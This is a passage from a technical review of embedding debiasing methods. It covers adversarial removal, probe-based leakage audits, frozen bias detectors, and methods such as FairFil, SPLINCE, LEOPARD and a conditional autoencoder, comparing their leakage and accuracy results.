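| Mentions, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5 → 75.6 |
| Mentions, age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7 → 72.5 |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing in the first experiment, but only about a sixth of it for gender.

These figures may understate the leakage because the probes were trained on the same tweets as the encoder, where adversarial training had hidden the attribute most effectively. When Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment and race audit with 166,000 new tweets, the probe's accuracy rose from 56.0% to 59.7%.

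They then tried to strengthen the adversary by giving it more hidden units, raising its weight in the loss, or using several adversaries at once. The table shows the probe's accuracy at the best setting for each change.

| Adversary | Race, sentiment task (%) | Gender (%) | Age (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.0 | 58.5 | 57.3 |
| Larger | 56.2 | 55.4 | 54.3 |
| Higher weight | 57.3 | 54.9 | 53.2 |
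| Five adversaries | 54.8 | 54.1 | 55.7 |

None of these changes helped reliably. An adversary with 5,000 hidden units instead of 300 left age easier to recover (60.2%) than no adversary. Tripling the weight raised the probe's accuracy on race to 60.2%, and at a weight of 5 the sentiment classifier never did better than guessing. With five adversaries, sentiment accuracy stayed at chance for the first five epochs, and with ten the encoder never learned the task. The best settings in the table also look slightly better than they are, because they were selected by the probe's score.

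Real data are rarely balanced, so Elazar and Goldberg also trained encoders on tweets in which each sentiment came mostly from one group. The probe then reached 73.5% without an adversary, 60.6% with one and 58.6% with five. Larger adversaries were less effective than the standard one, leaving the probe at 63.8% to 69.4%. The probe's own data were balanced, so it couldn't have reached these scores by inferring group from sentiment.

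### Whether the leakage extends to new text

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) repeated the gender and age experiments and tested the probes on other text. On new authors from the original collection, the probes still recovered gender from the debiased encoder with 53.7% accuracy and age with 53.5%. Accuracy for gender was 52.6% on tweets by 100 authors from outside the collection and 49.3% on hotel reviews.

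The encoder trained without an adversary gave similar results. The probe's accuracy fell from 56.8% on the original collection to 50.9% on the tweets by the 100 other authors. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned correlations specific to one sample, which would not bias decisions about new text.

This is a good reason to test a probe on more than one collection, but the conclusion is too broad. They did not retest race, for which Elazar and Goldberg had found the largest leak. On blogs, the probe recovered age from the debiased encoder with 55.1% accuracy, compared with 50.6% for the ordinary one. They also trained every probe on tweets. If such a probe fails on blogs, the cues it learned don't work there, but a probe trained on blogs might find others. Anyone who has the embeddings and some labelled blogs could train one.

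### A wider gap when the encoder must keep the whole sentence

Subramanian and colleagues found a much larger difference between adversary and probe. They audited a style-transfer model that compresses a review into a vector and reconstructs the review from that vector and a sentiment label. During training, a co-trained adversary tries to predict the sentiment from the vector. They then trained a new classifier of the same design on the finished vectors:

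| Weight on the adversary | Adversary (%) | New probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.5 | 93.8 |
| 0.1 | 57.6 | 94.5 |
| 1 | 52.8 | 86.1 |
| 10 | 51.9 | 85.2 |

At a weight of 0.1, the adversary already performed close to chance, but the probe performed slightly better than it had without adversarial training.

Some of the gap exists because sentiment is easier to detect in text than an author's race or gender. The reconstruction loss may explain more of it, since this encoder had to keep enough information to rebuild the review, while Elazar and Goldberg's had to keep only what one task needed. The dual objective's content loss similarly encourages an encoder to keep content, so this audit may be a better guide to that objective than theirs.

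### What the audits imply for a frozen detector

In all these studies the adversary kept learning. The audits don't establish that a frozen detector would leave more of the attribute in the embedding, though one might expect this because it can't adapt to the encoder. A co-trained adversary can score 50% partly because the encoder has just moved away from the cues the adversary was using, and a new probe does better because the encoder has stopped changing. With a frozen detector, the two don't keep adjusting to each other. Leakage also depends on the encoder, the content loss and the balance weight, so figures such as 56% or 85% don't carry over to other setups.

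In these audits, a score near 50% was poor evidence that the attribute had been removed, even though the adversary had kept relearning it throughout training. A neutral score from a frozen classifier is even weaker evidence, because the encoder only has to get a neutral score from one fixed function, and nothing in training detects the cues that function ignores.

### How a detector comes to miss a cue

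The three-number example shows how this can happen. In the "mothers" embedding, (6, 3, 2), the second and third numbers both encode gender. Suppose the detector learns from 1,000 biased and 1,000 neutral sentences. Every biased sentence has a 3 in the second position, but only ten also have a 2 in the third, perhaps because that cue is common in job advertisements but rare in the online comments used for training. The neutral sentences have 0 in both positions.

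Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the error times the number that weight multiplies, summed over the sentences. The errors on the biased sentences are all about the same size, so the sum is proportional to 1,000 × 3 = 3,000 for the second number and only 10 × 2 = 20 for the third. If both weights start at zero, the third number's weight will be about 1/150 of the second's. When the second weight reaches 2, the third is only about 0.013. By then the detector classifies its training sentences correctly, so the errors are small and the third weight hardly grows any further.

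We can train the "mothers" embedding against this detector, with a constant of −3 and λ = 0.5, keeping the first number at 6 for simplicity. The total loss is then lowest at about (6, −0.7, 2.1), where the detector gives a 1% probability of "biased". The neutrality loss has pushed the first cue slightly past zero. The second cue is a little stronger than before, because the content loss rewards similarity to the original and the neutrality loss barely counteracts it.

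A probe can now use the third number, but its accuracy depends on the sentences in the audit. Assume that the second number no longer separates the classes. If 60% of the biased job advertisements contain the rare cue, a probe can correctly classify all the neutral texts and 60% of the biased ones, which is 80% of a balanced test set. On text like the detector's training data, where only 1% of the biased sentences contain the cue, the same probe would score 50.5%, and the encoder would pass the audit. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that whether a probe can recover an attribute depends on the evaluation data as well as the model.

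Elazar and Goldberg found a related pattern in real tweets. They trained ten encoders, each with its own probe, and compared the tweets that at least nine probes labelled correctly with those on which the probes were evenly split. Words that appeared only in the first set of tweets were significantly rarer in the training data. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that the vectors for rare words had received too few updates to lose their association with one demographic group. In the made-up example, the detector, rather than the encoder, has too little training on the cue.

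Rare words probably explain only part of the leakage. When Elazar and Goldberg paired the word vectors from an encoder that leaked little with the recurrent network from a leaky one, the probe reached 67.8% accuracy. The reverse pairing gave 59.3%, so most of the leakage came from how the network combined words.

Weak cues can also add up. For example, the synthetic CVs that Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys studied still revealed gender without names, pronouns or titles.

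### Detectors that remove too much

A detector can also respond to features that are only correlated with the attribute. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when the attribute's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the first for profession (positive for nurses) and the second for gender (positive for women). Most of the nurses are women and most of the surgeons are men. The gender number is weaker for these typical cases than for the exceptions:

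| Group | Original embedding | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Male surgeons | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Female surgeons | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Male nurses | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

The second number alone is enough to determine everyone's gender. But many classifiers are trained to find the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, and logistic regression approaches the same boundary if it trains long enough on separable data. A boundary based only on gender has a margin of 1, while one that weights profession and gender equally has a margin of 1.41. The trained gender classifier therefore uses profession as much as gender.

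The last column shows the embeddings after removing the direction that this classifier uses. Female nurses and male surgeons now have the same embedding, so no later classifier can tell their professions apart. Female surgeons and male nurses remain distinguishable, so some gender information has survived. If the classifier were used as a frozen detector instead, the neutrality loss would change the embedding equally along profession and gender.

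#### Tests on a classifier that needs no debiasing

Kumar and colleagues tested the method from *Null It Out*, which trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction it uses, and repeats this many times. They first trained task classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the attribute, so the attribute could not help predict the task label. A good removal method should not change such a classifier.

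In one dataset, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the attribute was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". Whenever the task and attribute labels were correlated, repeated removal eventually reduced the task classifier to chance accuracy. On two sets of tweets, with gender and race as the attributes, accuracy fell below 60%.

Stopping earlier did not solve the problem. In a synthetic dataset, the task was to find number words such as "fifteen", the attribute to remove was sentence length, and the two labels agreed in 80% of examples. By the time task accuracy began to drop, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any removal. The method had mixed length into the features the classifier used.

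Adversarial training had similar problems. It reduced reliance on negation words without eliminating it, made no significant difference on the other datasets, and caused a classifier that had not used the attribute to start using it.

None of these tests included a loss that kept embeddings close to the originals. The dual objective's content loss should prevent a complete collapse, but it doesn't correct the detector's weights. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any method guided by such a classifier will fail in similar ways, but their proofs assume a fixed representation and linear classifiers, so they don't cover a whole BERT encoder.

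#### When a failed audit is misleading

The same correlations complicate the audit, because a probe can predict gender from profession alone. An auditor can avoid this by balancing the probe's data, as Elazar and Goldberg did, or by measuring leakage among people with the same task label.

Kumar and colleagues also object to treating every leak as a failure of debiasing, because an embedding can contain an attribute that the task classifier never uses. They propose a spuriousness score that measures use directly. It takes the examples that break the usual pattern, such as male nurses and female surgeons, and compares the classifier's accuracy on them with that of a classifier trained without access to the correlation:

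spuriousness = |1 − accuracy / accuracy of the clean classifier|

If the clean classifier gets 80% of these cases right and the audited one gets 60%, the score is 0.25. This measure suits an organisation that controls every use of the embedding, but it gives no protection if someone else later trains a classifier that uses the attribute.

### Replies in defence of classifier-guided removal

Some uses may not need complete removal of the attribute. Subramanian and colleagues concluded from their audit that a rewriting system doesn't need a vector free of the original attribute. They dropped the adversary and trained the decoder to override the old attribute with the new one, which produced better text in their tests. The same reasoning applies to Tokpo and Calders's system, which releases only the rewritten sentence, so a trace of gender in the embedding matters only if it affects the choice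 of words.

Parikh and colleagues argue that some demographic information is inseparable from the task, so designers should keep only as much as accurate and fair prediction requires. In their tests on tabular data and chest X-rays, models trained in the ordinary way encoded more than that. Making the groups' representations similar within each task label reduced the demographic information that probes could recover, and usually lowered the task AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.03.

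Partial removal is much less suitable if the organisation shares its embeddings. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods on six tabular datasets, using an automated search for the best probe. An adversarially trained model made fair decisions on criminal-justice data, but its representations still revealed the protected attribute. Cerrato and colleagues warn against distributing such representations for other tasks. Simai and colleagues add that too little erasure can give a false sense of protection.

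Designers can also retrain, combine or replace the detector between rounds. In the two-cue example, a second detector trained on the debiased embeddings would learn to use the third number if its training sentences contained the rare cue often enough. A detector retrained on the same comments would miss the cue again. Elazar and Goldberg's results give this approach modest support. Five adversaries left less leakage than one, but resetting the adversary's weights every few epochs brought no further improvement. Kumar and colleagues' experiments show that too many rounds are risky, because each round against a new classifier may remove more of the content.

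Designers can also protect chosen content explicitly, as Holstege and colleagues do with their eraser. Holstege and colleagues expect this to help most when the later classifier is fixed or is trained with regularisation, a penalty on large weights. The method requires knowing the task in advance, and it protects only the linear part of the task information.

### What a sound audit must include

The test sentences should come from the setting where the organisation will use the encoder, and from authors absent from the training data for the encoder, the detector and the probe. The auditor should also run the original probe on a second collection, to see whether the same cues work there, and train and test a new probe on that collection, to see whether it has cues of its own.

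An audit needs more than one probe, and some must be nonlinear, because nonlinear classifiers can recover attributes after linear removal (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025, *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*). Parikh and colleagues trained five probes on separate data: logistic regression, a tree-based model and three neural networks. They repeated the training with three random seeds and reported the highest probe score, both overall and within each task label. No method they tested reduced leakage to chance. If designers use a probe's results to improve the encoder, they need new probes and new test data for the final audit.

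A probe's accuracy should be compared with a baseline, because chance accuracy differs between datasets. An accuracy of 56% was a clear leak in Elazar and Goldberg's balanced tweets, but Simai and colleagues describe it as roughly chance for gender in a collection of biographies, where one gender is more common. The auditor should also run the same probes on the original embeddings. If they fail there too, as some of Barrett and colleagues' did, a low score after debiasing is not evidence that the debiasing worked. The auditor can also shuffle the attribute labels. If a probe still beats guessing, that suggests a mistake in the audit, such as the same sentences appearing in both training and test data.

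Finally, the audit has to measure content on the same embeddings, since an encoder that outputs the same vector for every sentence would pass every test for leakage. Average task accuracy can hide damage to small groups, so the auditor should report accuracy separately for groups such as male nurses and female surgeons. Kumar and colleagues' check is also worth running. It applies the removal method to a classifier that doesn't use the attribute, to see whether the classifier starts using it.

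## Comparisons with other ways of removing an attribute

Designers don't need a classifier to measure bias in an embedding. The filter in *FairFil* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2021) and the content-conditional debiasing of Deng and colleagues instead use versions of a text that differ only in gender. SPLINCE (Holstege and colleagues) and H-SAL, from *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), are linear formulas. Four methods also target nonlinear traces of the attribute: LEOPARD (Saillenfest and Lemberger), Obliviator (Akbari and colleagues, 2026), the projection in *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026), and the conditional autoencoder of Simai and colleagues.

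| Method | What plays the detector | What protects content | What is frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual objective | Frozen bias classifier | Cosine with the original embedding | Detector, reference encoder |
| FairFil | Network that keeps learning to predict the gendered word | Match with a gender-swapped copy | Encoder |
| Content-conditional debiasing | Unequal distances to a neutral text | Original embeddings of neutral texts | Copy of the original encoder |
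| SPLINCE | Covariance with the attribute | Covariance with the task label | Encoder |
| H-SAL | Covariance with the author's self-description | Limit on the directions removed | Encoder |
| LEOPARD | Kernel distance between groups | Limit on the directions removed | Encoder |
| KINDER | Group averages of nonlinear features | Removal of only the directions that differ | Encoder (optional) |
| Obliviator | Kernel measure of dependence | Kernel dependence on the original embedding | Encoder |
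| Conditional autoencoder | Kernel measure of dependence | Reconstruction, given the attribute | Encoder |

Only the dual objective depends on a frozen classifier. The other methods either calculate the removal directly from the data or remeasure the bias as the embeddings change. Most of them freeze the encoder, which the dual objective retrains.

### A filter on a frozen encoder

FairFil adds one trainable layer, the filter, to a frozen BERT. For each training sentence, such as "He is good at playing his basketball", Cheng and colleagues swap the gendered words to make a copy about a woman. Both versions pass through BERT and the filter. The first loss is lower when a scoring network can pick out a sentence's own copy from the 128 copies in the batch, so the filtered embedding has to keep what the two versions have in common.

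On its own, this loss can reward the filter for keeping gender, although gender is meant to drop out because it differs between the versions. The copy of a sentence about a man is always about a woman, so a scoring network that can detect gender can rule out every copy about a man. The gender of one version determines the gender of the other, which adds to the mutual information that the loss maximises.

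A second loss works against this. Another network learns to predict the gendered word's vector from the filtered embedding, while the filter learns to make that prediction no better for the right word than for words from other sentences. This gives an upper bound on how much information about the word remains. Fooling a classifier gives no such bound, but the bound is reliable only if the network's probabilities are close to the true ones. Since this network keeps learning, it is more like a co-trained adversary than a frozen detector.

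Cheng and colleagues measure bias with SEAT, an association test that checks, for example, whether sentences with men's names are closer to sentences about careers than sentences with women's names are. An effect size of zero means no such association. Over six tests, the average absolute effect size was 0.354 for BERT, 0.179 with the first loss alone and 0.150 with both losses. An earlier method that subtracts a few gender directions reached 0.256.

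They also fine-tuned BERT on three language tasks with the filter in place. Accuracy fell from 92.7% to 91.6% on sentiment, from 57.6% to 56.5% on judging grammar, and from 91.3% to 90.8% on matching questions to answers. After the sentiment task, the average effect size was 0.182 with the filter and 0.291 without it, but the whole difference comes from one test, which pairs names with mathematics and the arts. The effect on that test was 0.099 with the filter and 1.153 without it. Over the other five tests, the average was higher with the filter (0.198) than without it (0.118).

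SEAT measures stereotyped associations, not leakage. Cheng and colleagues trained no probe, so their results don't show whether gender was still recoverable.

### Equal distances from a neutral text

Deng and colleagues allow an embedding to keep gender if the male and female versions of a text are equally far from the neutral version. Like the dual objective, their loss has two parts:

total loss = bias loss + β × representation loss

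The bias loss is how much the male and female versions differ in their similarity to the neutral text. The representation loss is the distance between the neutral text's new embedding and its embedding from a frozen copy of the original encoder.

That frozen copy serves as a reference encoder only for neutral texts. The dual objective instead compares a biased sentence with its own original embedding, so the content loss pulls the new embedding back toward the bias. Deng and colleagues avoid this conflict, but their method needs matched versions of every training text.

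Meeting their standard does not prevent leakage. Suppose "parents" is (6, 0, 0) as before, and training moves "mothers" to (6, 2, 0) and "fathers" to (6, −2, 0). Both are 2 away from the neutral phrase, so the bias loss is zero, but the sign of the second number always separates them.

Deng and colleagues got matched texts by having ChatGPT and Gemini rewrite news sentences, which gave about 43,000 sets from each model. An automatic check of gendered words accepted 82.2% of ChatGPT's sets and 83.4% of Gemini's. Some rewrites change more than gender. In one published sample, a sentence about "Rumsfeld" becomes one about "the individual" in the neutral version and "Rachel" in the female one.

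They varied β and tested BERT on StereoSet, in which a model chooses words to complete sentences. One score is the percentage of cases in which it chooses a sensible word over an unrelated one. The other is the percentage in which it chooses a stereotyped word over one that goes against the stereotype, and its ideal value is 50.

| | Sensible (%) | Stereotyped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 86.3 | 59.7 |
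| β = 0 | 64.4 | 51.0 |
| β = 0.5 | 73.7 | 53.7 |
| β = 1 | 82.9 | 54.9 |
| β = 1.5 | 84.3 | 57.6 |

Without the frozen reference, the model lost 22 points on the first score. As β increased, its choices became more sensible but also more stereotyped. Tokpo and Calders published no comparable curve for λ.

The evidence suggests that debiasing at β = 1 preserved the encoder's usefulness but didn't improve it. Average accuracy on four language tasks rose from 72.0% to 76.6%, which Deng and colleagues take as a sign that debiasing can improve an encoder. All of the increase comes from one small task, where accuracy rose from 38.0% to 56.3%. All six RoBERTa models in the study also scored exactly 56.3% on that task, probably because each gave the same answer to every example. Average accuracy on the other three tasks was 83.3% both before and after debiasing.

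Bias fell modestly on two other tests. The average SEAT effect fell from 0.36 to 0.26. In a search test, the male share of results deviated from one half by an average of 0.11, down from 0.16. FairFil started from a similar SEAT average and ended at 0.150, but this doesn't show that it is better, because Deng and colleagues used a large version of BERT and the individual tests started from different values.

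### Linear erasure that preserves the task signal

SPLINCE adds one condition to LEACE: the embedding's covariance with the task label must stay the same.

An example with two numbers shows what this does. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, that gender is correlated only with x₁, and that the covariance with the task label is (0.6, 0.8). The two methods then give:

LEACE: (x₁, x₂) → (0, x₂)

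SPLINCE: (x₁, x₂) → (0.75x₂, x₂)

LEACE reduces the covariance with the task label to (0, 0.8). SPLINCE restores the first entry to 0.6 by putting a scaled copy of x₂ in the first position. Both outputs depend only on x₂, so the copy adds no information, and a linear classifier retrained without regularisation makes the same predictions on either. A frozen classifier will score them differently. If its weights are 0.6 and 0.8, its score is 0.8x₂ after LEACE and 1.25x₂ after SPLINCE.

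Holstege and colleagues tested this situation on the last layer of three Llama language models. Each prompt names a profession with two scores. One measures how strongly stereotypes link the profession to men (high for "plumber", low for "nurse"), and the other measures how strongly the word's meaning links it to men (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" change when a score rises by one, so a factor of 1 means no effect.

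| Model and score | Original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, stereotype | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 13B, stereotype | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B, stereotype | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 7B, meaning | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B, meaning | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B, meaning | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed the stereotype effect and slightly reversed it. SPLINCE kept more of the effect of meaning, but in the Llama 2 models it made that effect much stronger than it was originally. The same happens in the two-number example, where the weight on x₂ rises from 0.8 to 1.25. Preserving a covariance does not guarantee that a fixed model will use the embedding as it did before. Holstege and colleagues also warn that SPLINCE can distort embeddings and sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

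SPLINCE showed a clearer benefit on biographies, where the profession classifier was retrained with regularisation. Its advantage over LEACE grew as profession and gender became more strongly associated in the training data, which is when ordinary erasure does the most damage.

### Erasure without attribute labels

Almost all of these methods require information about which group each training text belongs to, or which words reveal the group. H-SAL instead uses the short profiles that users write about themselves. Shao and colleagues tested it on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They embedded each answer together with its question, embedded the user's profile separately, and calculated how the two embeddings vary together. They then removed the 50 directions in which the answer embeddings vary most closely with the profile embeddings.

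They trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was rated as helpful, and measured how much the rate of correct predictions differed between groups of authors. The comparison method, SAL, removes directions that vary with the actual group labels. These results are averages over three language models, with gaps in percentage points:

| Site and attribute | Gap: original, SAL, H-SAL | Accuracy (%): original, SAL, H-SAL |
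|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, country | 11.5, 3.4, 2.0 | 67.4, 66.8, 65.1 |
| Stack Overflow, reputation | 8.6, 0.2, 0.3 | 69.2, 68.4, 67.5 |
| Stack Overflow, gender | 0.3, 0.8, 1.5 | 56.7, 56.1, 54.3 |
| Mathematics, country | 9.7, 7.1, 4.2 | 61.0, 60.9, 57.1 |
| English, country | 10.1, 9.8, 9.4 | 59.3, 59.5, 57.8 |

H-SAL often narrowed the gap at least as much as SAL did, without using group labels. Removing 50 random directions had little effect, so the choice of directions mattered. But the comparison with SAL is uneven because SAL removed only as many directions as the labels define, which is very few for a binary attribute. H-SAL's advantage may come partly from removing more directions.

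Removing more of the attribute also loses more content. On the mathematics site, accuracy fell from 61.0% to 57.1%. Guessing would give 50%, so the classifier lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. Some of that loss is probably inherent in the method, because profiles describe expertise as well as identity. In one of the paper's examples, a profile mentions the programming language C# and the answer is about C#, so removing what the two share would remove part of the topic.

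### Matching the whole distribution

Equal group averages stop linear classifiers, but other classifiers can use differences in shape. LEOPARD trains a linear projection to make the groups' entire distributions alike. Its detector is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar embeddings are within each group and across groups:

MMD² = average similarity within group A + average similarity within group B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

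Similarity here is a Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. In the earlier example, one group's values are −1 and 1 and the other's are all 0. With a kernel of e^(−distance²/2), the average similarity is 0.57 within the first group, 1 within the second and 0.61 between them, so MMD² is about 0.35. MMD detects the difference even though both groups have a mean of 0, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

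The designer protects content by choosing how many dimensions the projection keeps. Saillenfest and Lemberger found that the method worked better after a LEACE-style projection had removed the attribute's linear traces. Using BERT embeddings of biographies, they compared the method with FaRM and KRaM, which train a neural network to spread out the embeddings within each group.

| Method | Gender probe (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
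|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| FaRM | 58.8 | 55.6 |
| KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1 | 54.1 |

Always guessing the more common gender would be correct 53.5% of the time. With 150 dimensions, LEOPARD leaked slightly less gender information than the other two methods, and its profession accuracy was about 10 to 14 points higher. But FaRM did better on a second measure of leakage, based on how hard it is to train a probe to predict gender.

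On DIAL, a set of tweets labelled by dialect as a proxy for race, however, FaRM and KRaM did better than LEOPARD. They reduced a probe's accuracy on race from 88.0% to 53.7% and kept sentiment accuracy at 73.9%. LEOPARD, keeping 15 dimensions, left race accuracy at 57.2% and sentiment accuracy at 70.2%. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute LEOPARD's weaker result to its linear projection, which has to discard many dimensions to remove an attribute that the encoder represents nonlinearly.

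KINDER instead applies a nonlinear step first, expanding each embedding into a long list of random cosine features. This turns a difference in spread between groups, such as when one group's values are −1 and 1 and the other's are all 0, into a difference in averages. It then projects out the directions in which the groups' averages differ. KINDER can be applied to finished embeddings or used as a layer in a network while it trains on its usual task.

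Mogharabin and colleagues prove that the result can be independent of the attribute, so that no later classifier could recover the attribute from it, but the proof assumes an affine model of how group membership changes the features. Without that assumption, equal averages in the expanded space prevent linear classifiers on the new features from recovering the attribute, but not necessarily nonlinear ones. The output is also no longer in the original embedding space, so it can't replace the original embedding in a search engine that compares vectors by cosine similarity, or in a classifier that isn't retrained.

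### Reconstruction with a measure of dependence

The autoencoder of Simai and colleagues, published in October 2026, has the closest structure to the dual objective, with one term for content and one for the attribute:

total loss = average of |x − d(e(x), c)|² + λ × HSIC(e(x), c)

Here x is a language model's frozen embedding and c is the attribute. The encoder e compresses x into 512 numbers, z, and the decoder d is trained to reconstruct x from z and c. This λ multiplies only the second term, so it is not a balance weight between 0 and 1.

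HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures whether texts with similar embeddings tend to have the same attribute. For two groups, it is proportional to the MMD² that LEOPARD minimises. Simai and colleagues estimate HSIC from each batch of 16,384 embeddings, so there are no classifier weights to go out of date. They also scale each z to a length of 1 before computing HSIC, because otherwise the encoder could lower it by shrinking its output. The dual objective has no similar safeguard against an encoder that lengthens its output.

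#### Why the decoder receives the attribute

In the three-number example, "mothers" is (6, 3, 2) and "parents" is (6, 0, 0). The autoencoder could store just the 6 in z. Given the label, the decoder would add (3, 2) for "mothers" and nothing for "parents", so both reconstructions would be perfect even though z contained no gender information.

Obliviator also minimises HSIC with the attribute, but it protects content by keeping the HSIC between the new embedding and the original high. Its supervised version does the same with the task labels. Simai and colleagues object that high HSIC is not the same as high information. Multiplying an embedding by a tiny number brings the HSIC close to zero but loses no information, because the scaling can be reversed. Maximising HSIC may therefore favour content that suits the kernel over more important content.

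#### A sufficient condition for full erasure

To find out what an ideal solution would achieve, Simai and colleagues assume that x = f(u, c), where u is all the other content. Different combinations of u and c must give different embeddings, and u must be independent of c. Now suppose that z is independent of c. Since z is a function of x,

I(X; Z) = H(X|C) − H(X|Z, C)

If the decoder also reconstructs x perfectly from z and c, the last term is zero. Then I(X; Z) = H(X|C) = H(U), which is the most information about x that any function of x can preserve while staying independent of the attribute.

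Independence and perfect reconstruction are therefore sufficient for full erasure with no avoidable loss of content. But the proof assumes the erasure, because independence is one of its conditions, and it does not show that training on a finite dataset will meet either condition.

The assumption that u and c are independent fails in many real datasets, including biographies, where profession and gender are associated. Simai and colleagues tested this case in a simulation with three content numbers and an attribute with four classes. They varied how strongly the attribute depended on the first number, from not at all to completely. A neural probe's accuracy at predicting the attribute stayed near chance (25%) throughout, and the other two numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable. Only the first number gradually became harder to recover, so in this small artificial case the method removed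 the content tied to the attribute and kept the rest.

#### Results on biographies and tweets

Simai and colleagues compared profession accuracy at similar levels of gender leakage on Bias in Bios, a collection of biographies covering 28 professions. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.7% of the time. The last column covers both versions of Obliviator, and most figures are approximate.

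| Embeddings from | Gender probe (%) | Profession, autoencoder (%) | Profession, Obliviator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56 | 74 | 56 to 61 |
| GPT-2 | 58 | 70 | 56 to 65 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57 | 76 | 50 to 70 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63 | 81 | 66 to 74 |

Profession accuracy on the original BERT embeddings was 80.5%, so near-complete erasure lowered it by about 6 points. The Llama result preserves the most content, but a probe still predicts the attribute with 63% accuracy, which means the embeddings clearly still contain information about it.

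Removing more gender information still lowers profession accuracy. With λ = 5 on BERT, gender probe accuracy was 60.4% and profession accuracy was 76.3% after 200 epochs of training. After 500 epochs, the figures were 54.7% and 72.3%.

On DIAL, the autoencoder was about as good as supervised Obliviator for detecting whether a tweet mentions another user. For sentiment, Simai and colleagues also measured demographic parity, here the average difference between the dialect groups in how often the classifier predicts each sentiment. When this difference was about 0.03, the autoencoder reached roughly 69% accuracy, compared with about 60% for unsupervised Obliviator and 67% for the supervised version, which, unlike the autoencoder, had access to the sentiment labels during erasure.

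#### Dependence that remains

The embeddings do not meet the theorem's independence condition. Simai and colleagues tested this on new tweets by comparing the HSIC with its values after shuffling the dialect labels. With 1,000 tweets at a time, none of 20 tests detected dependence. With 5,000, 13 of 20 did on the mention task and 10 of 20 on sentiment, whereas chance would produce about one. The remaining dependence is small, as the HSIC had fallen by a factor of at least 67.

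The choice of probe also affects how accurately dialect can be recovered. On the mention task, where guessing gives 50.1% accuracy, one neural network recovered dialect with 52.9% accuracy. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar tweets, reached 57.3%.

### Changing a frozen model's output without removing gender

One of Simai and colleagues' side experiments bears on whether getting the desired output from a fixed model means that an attribute is gone. Their decoder takes the attribute as an input, so giving it the opposite gender produces a changed embedding. They applied this to the final state of Llama 2 7B after it had processed a biography, and checked whether the model's frozen output layer now favoured words of the new gender. Then they trained new probes to recover the original gender from the changed states.

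| Method | Probe recovers original gender (%) | Output favours new gender (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 78.1 | – | 56.2 |
| Mean matching | 93.8 | 81.4 | 56.2 |
| Activation addition | 99.3 | 92.6 | 56.2 |
| Matching means and covariances | 89.1 | 90.2 | 54.4 |
| Conditional autoencoder | 63.3 | 99.2 | 49.5 |

The three simpler methods changed the output in most cases and made the original gender easier to recover, probably because they shift women's and men's states differently, so the shift itself marks the original group. The same problem arises when two groups swap sides of a frozen detector's boundary. The autoencoder removed much of the gender information but also lost the most content.

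None of these methods trains against the output layer, so the experiment does not test the dual objective. It does show that, of a fixed model's response and the information in an embedding, one can increase while the other decreases.

### Whether the studies are comparable

None of these studies includes a method that trains against a frozen bias classifier, so they cannot show how the dual objective ranks. Simai and colleagues come closest because they include the repeated linear erasure of *Null It Out*. Their comparison has no co-trained adversary either, so the leakage that Elazar and Goldberg measured can't be used for an indirect comparison.

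Comparing figures from different papers can be misleading even when the datasets have the same name. FaRM's 73.9% sentiment accuracy on DIAL, with race leakage near chance, is higher than the autoencoder's 69%, but Saillenfest and Lemberger used tweets balanced by dialect and an encoder already fine-tuned for sentiment. Simai and colleagues used general BERT embeddings, and 63% of their tweets were in Standard American English.

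The two studies are more alike on biographies, where both use the same kind of BERT embedding. Saillenfest and Lemberger average the accuracy of a standard probe over five runs. Simai and colleagues use a stricter test, reporting the best of three attempts with a deeper network, so a weak probe is unlikely to explain the autoencoder's higher profession accuracy (74% against LEOPARD's 65.5% at similar leakage). Simai and colleagues also ran LEOPARD with their own probes, and it again preserved less content or leaked more.

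Their procedure still makes the results look better than a typical run would, because they train each configuration five times and report the run with the best combination of accuracy and leakage. They do this for every method, so it need not favour theirs, but it makes a 2-point lead over supervised Obliviator on tweets weak evidence. The lead of 13 to 18 points on BERT biographies is much harder to explain by the selection of the best run.

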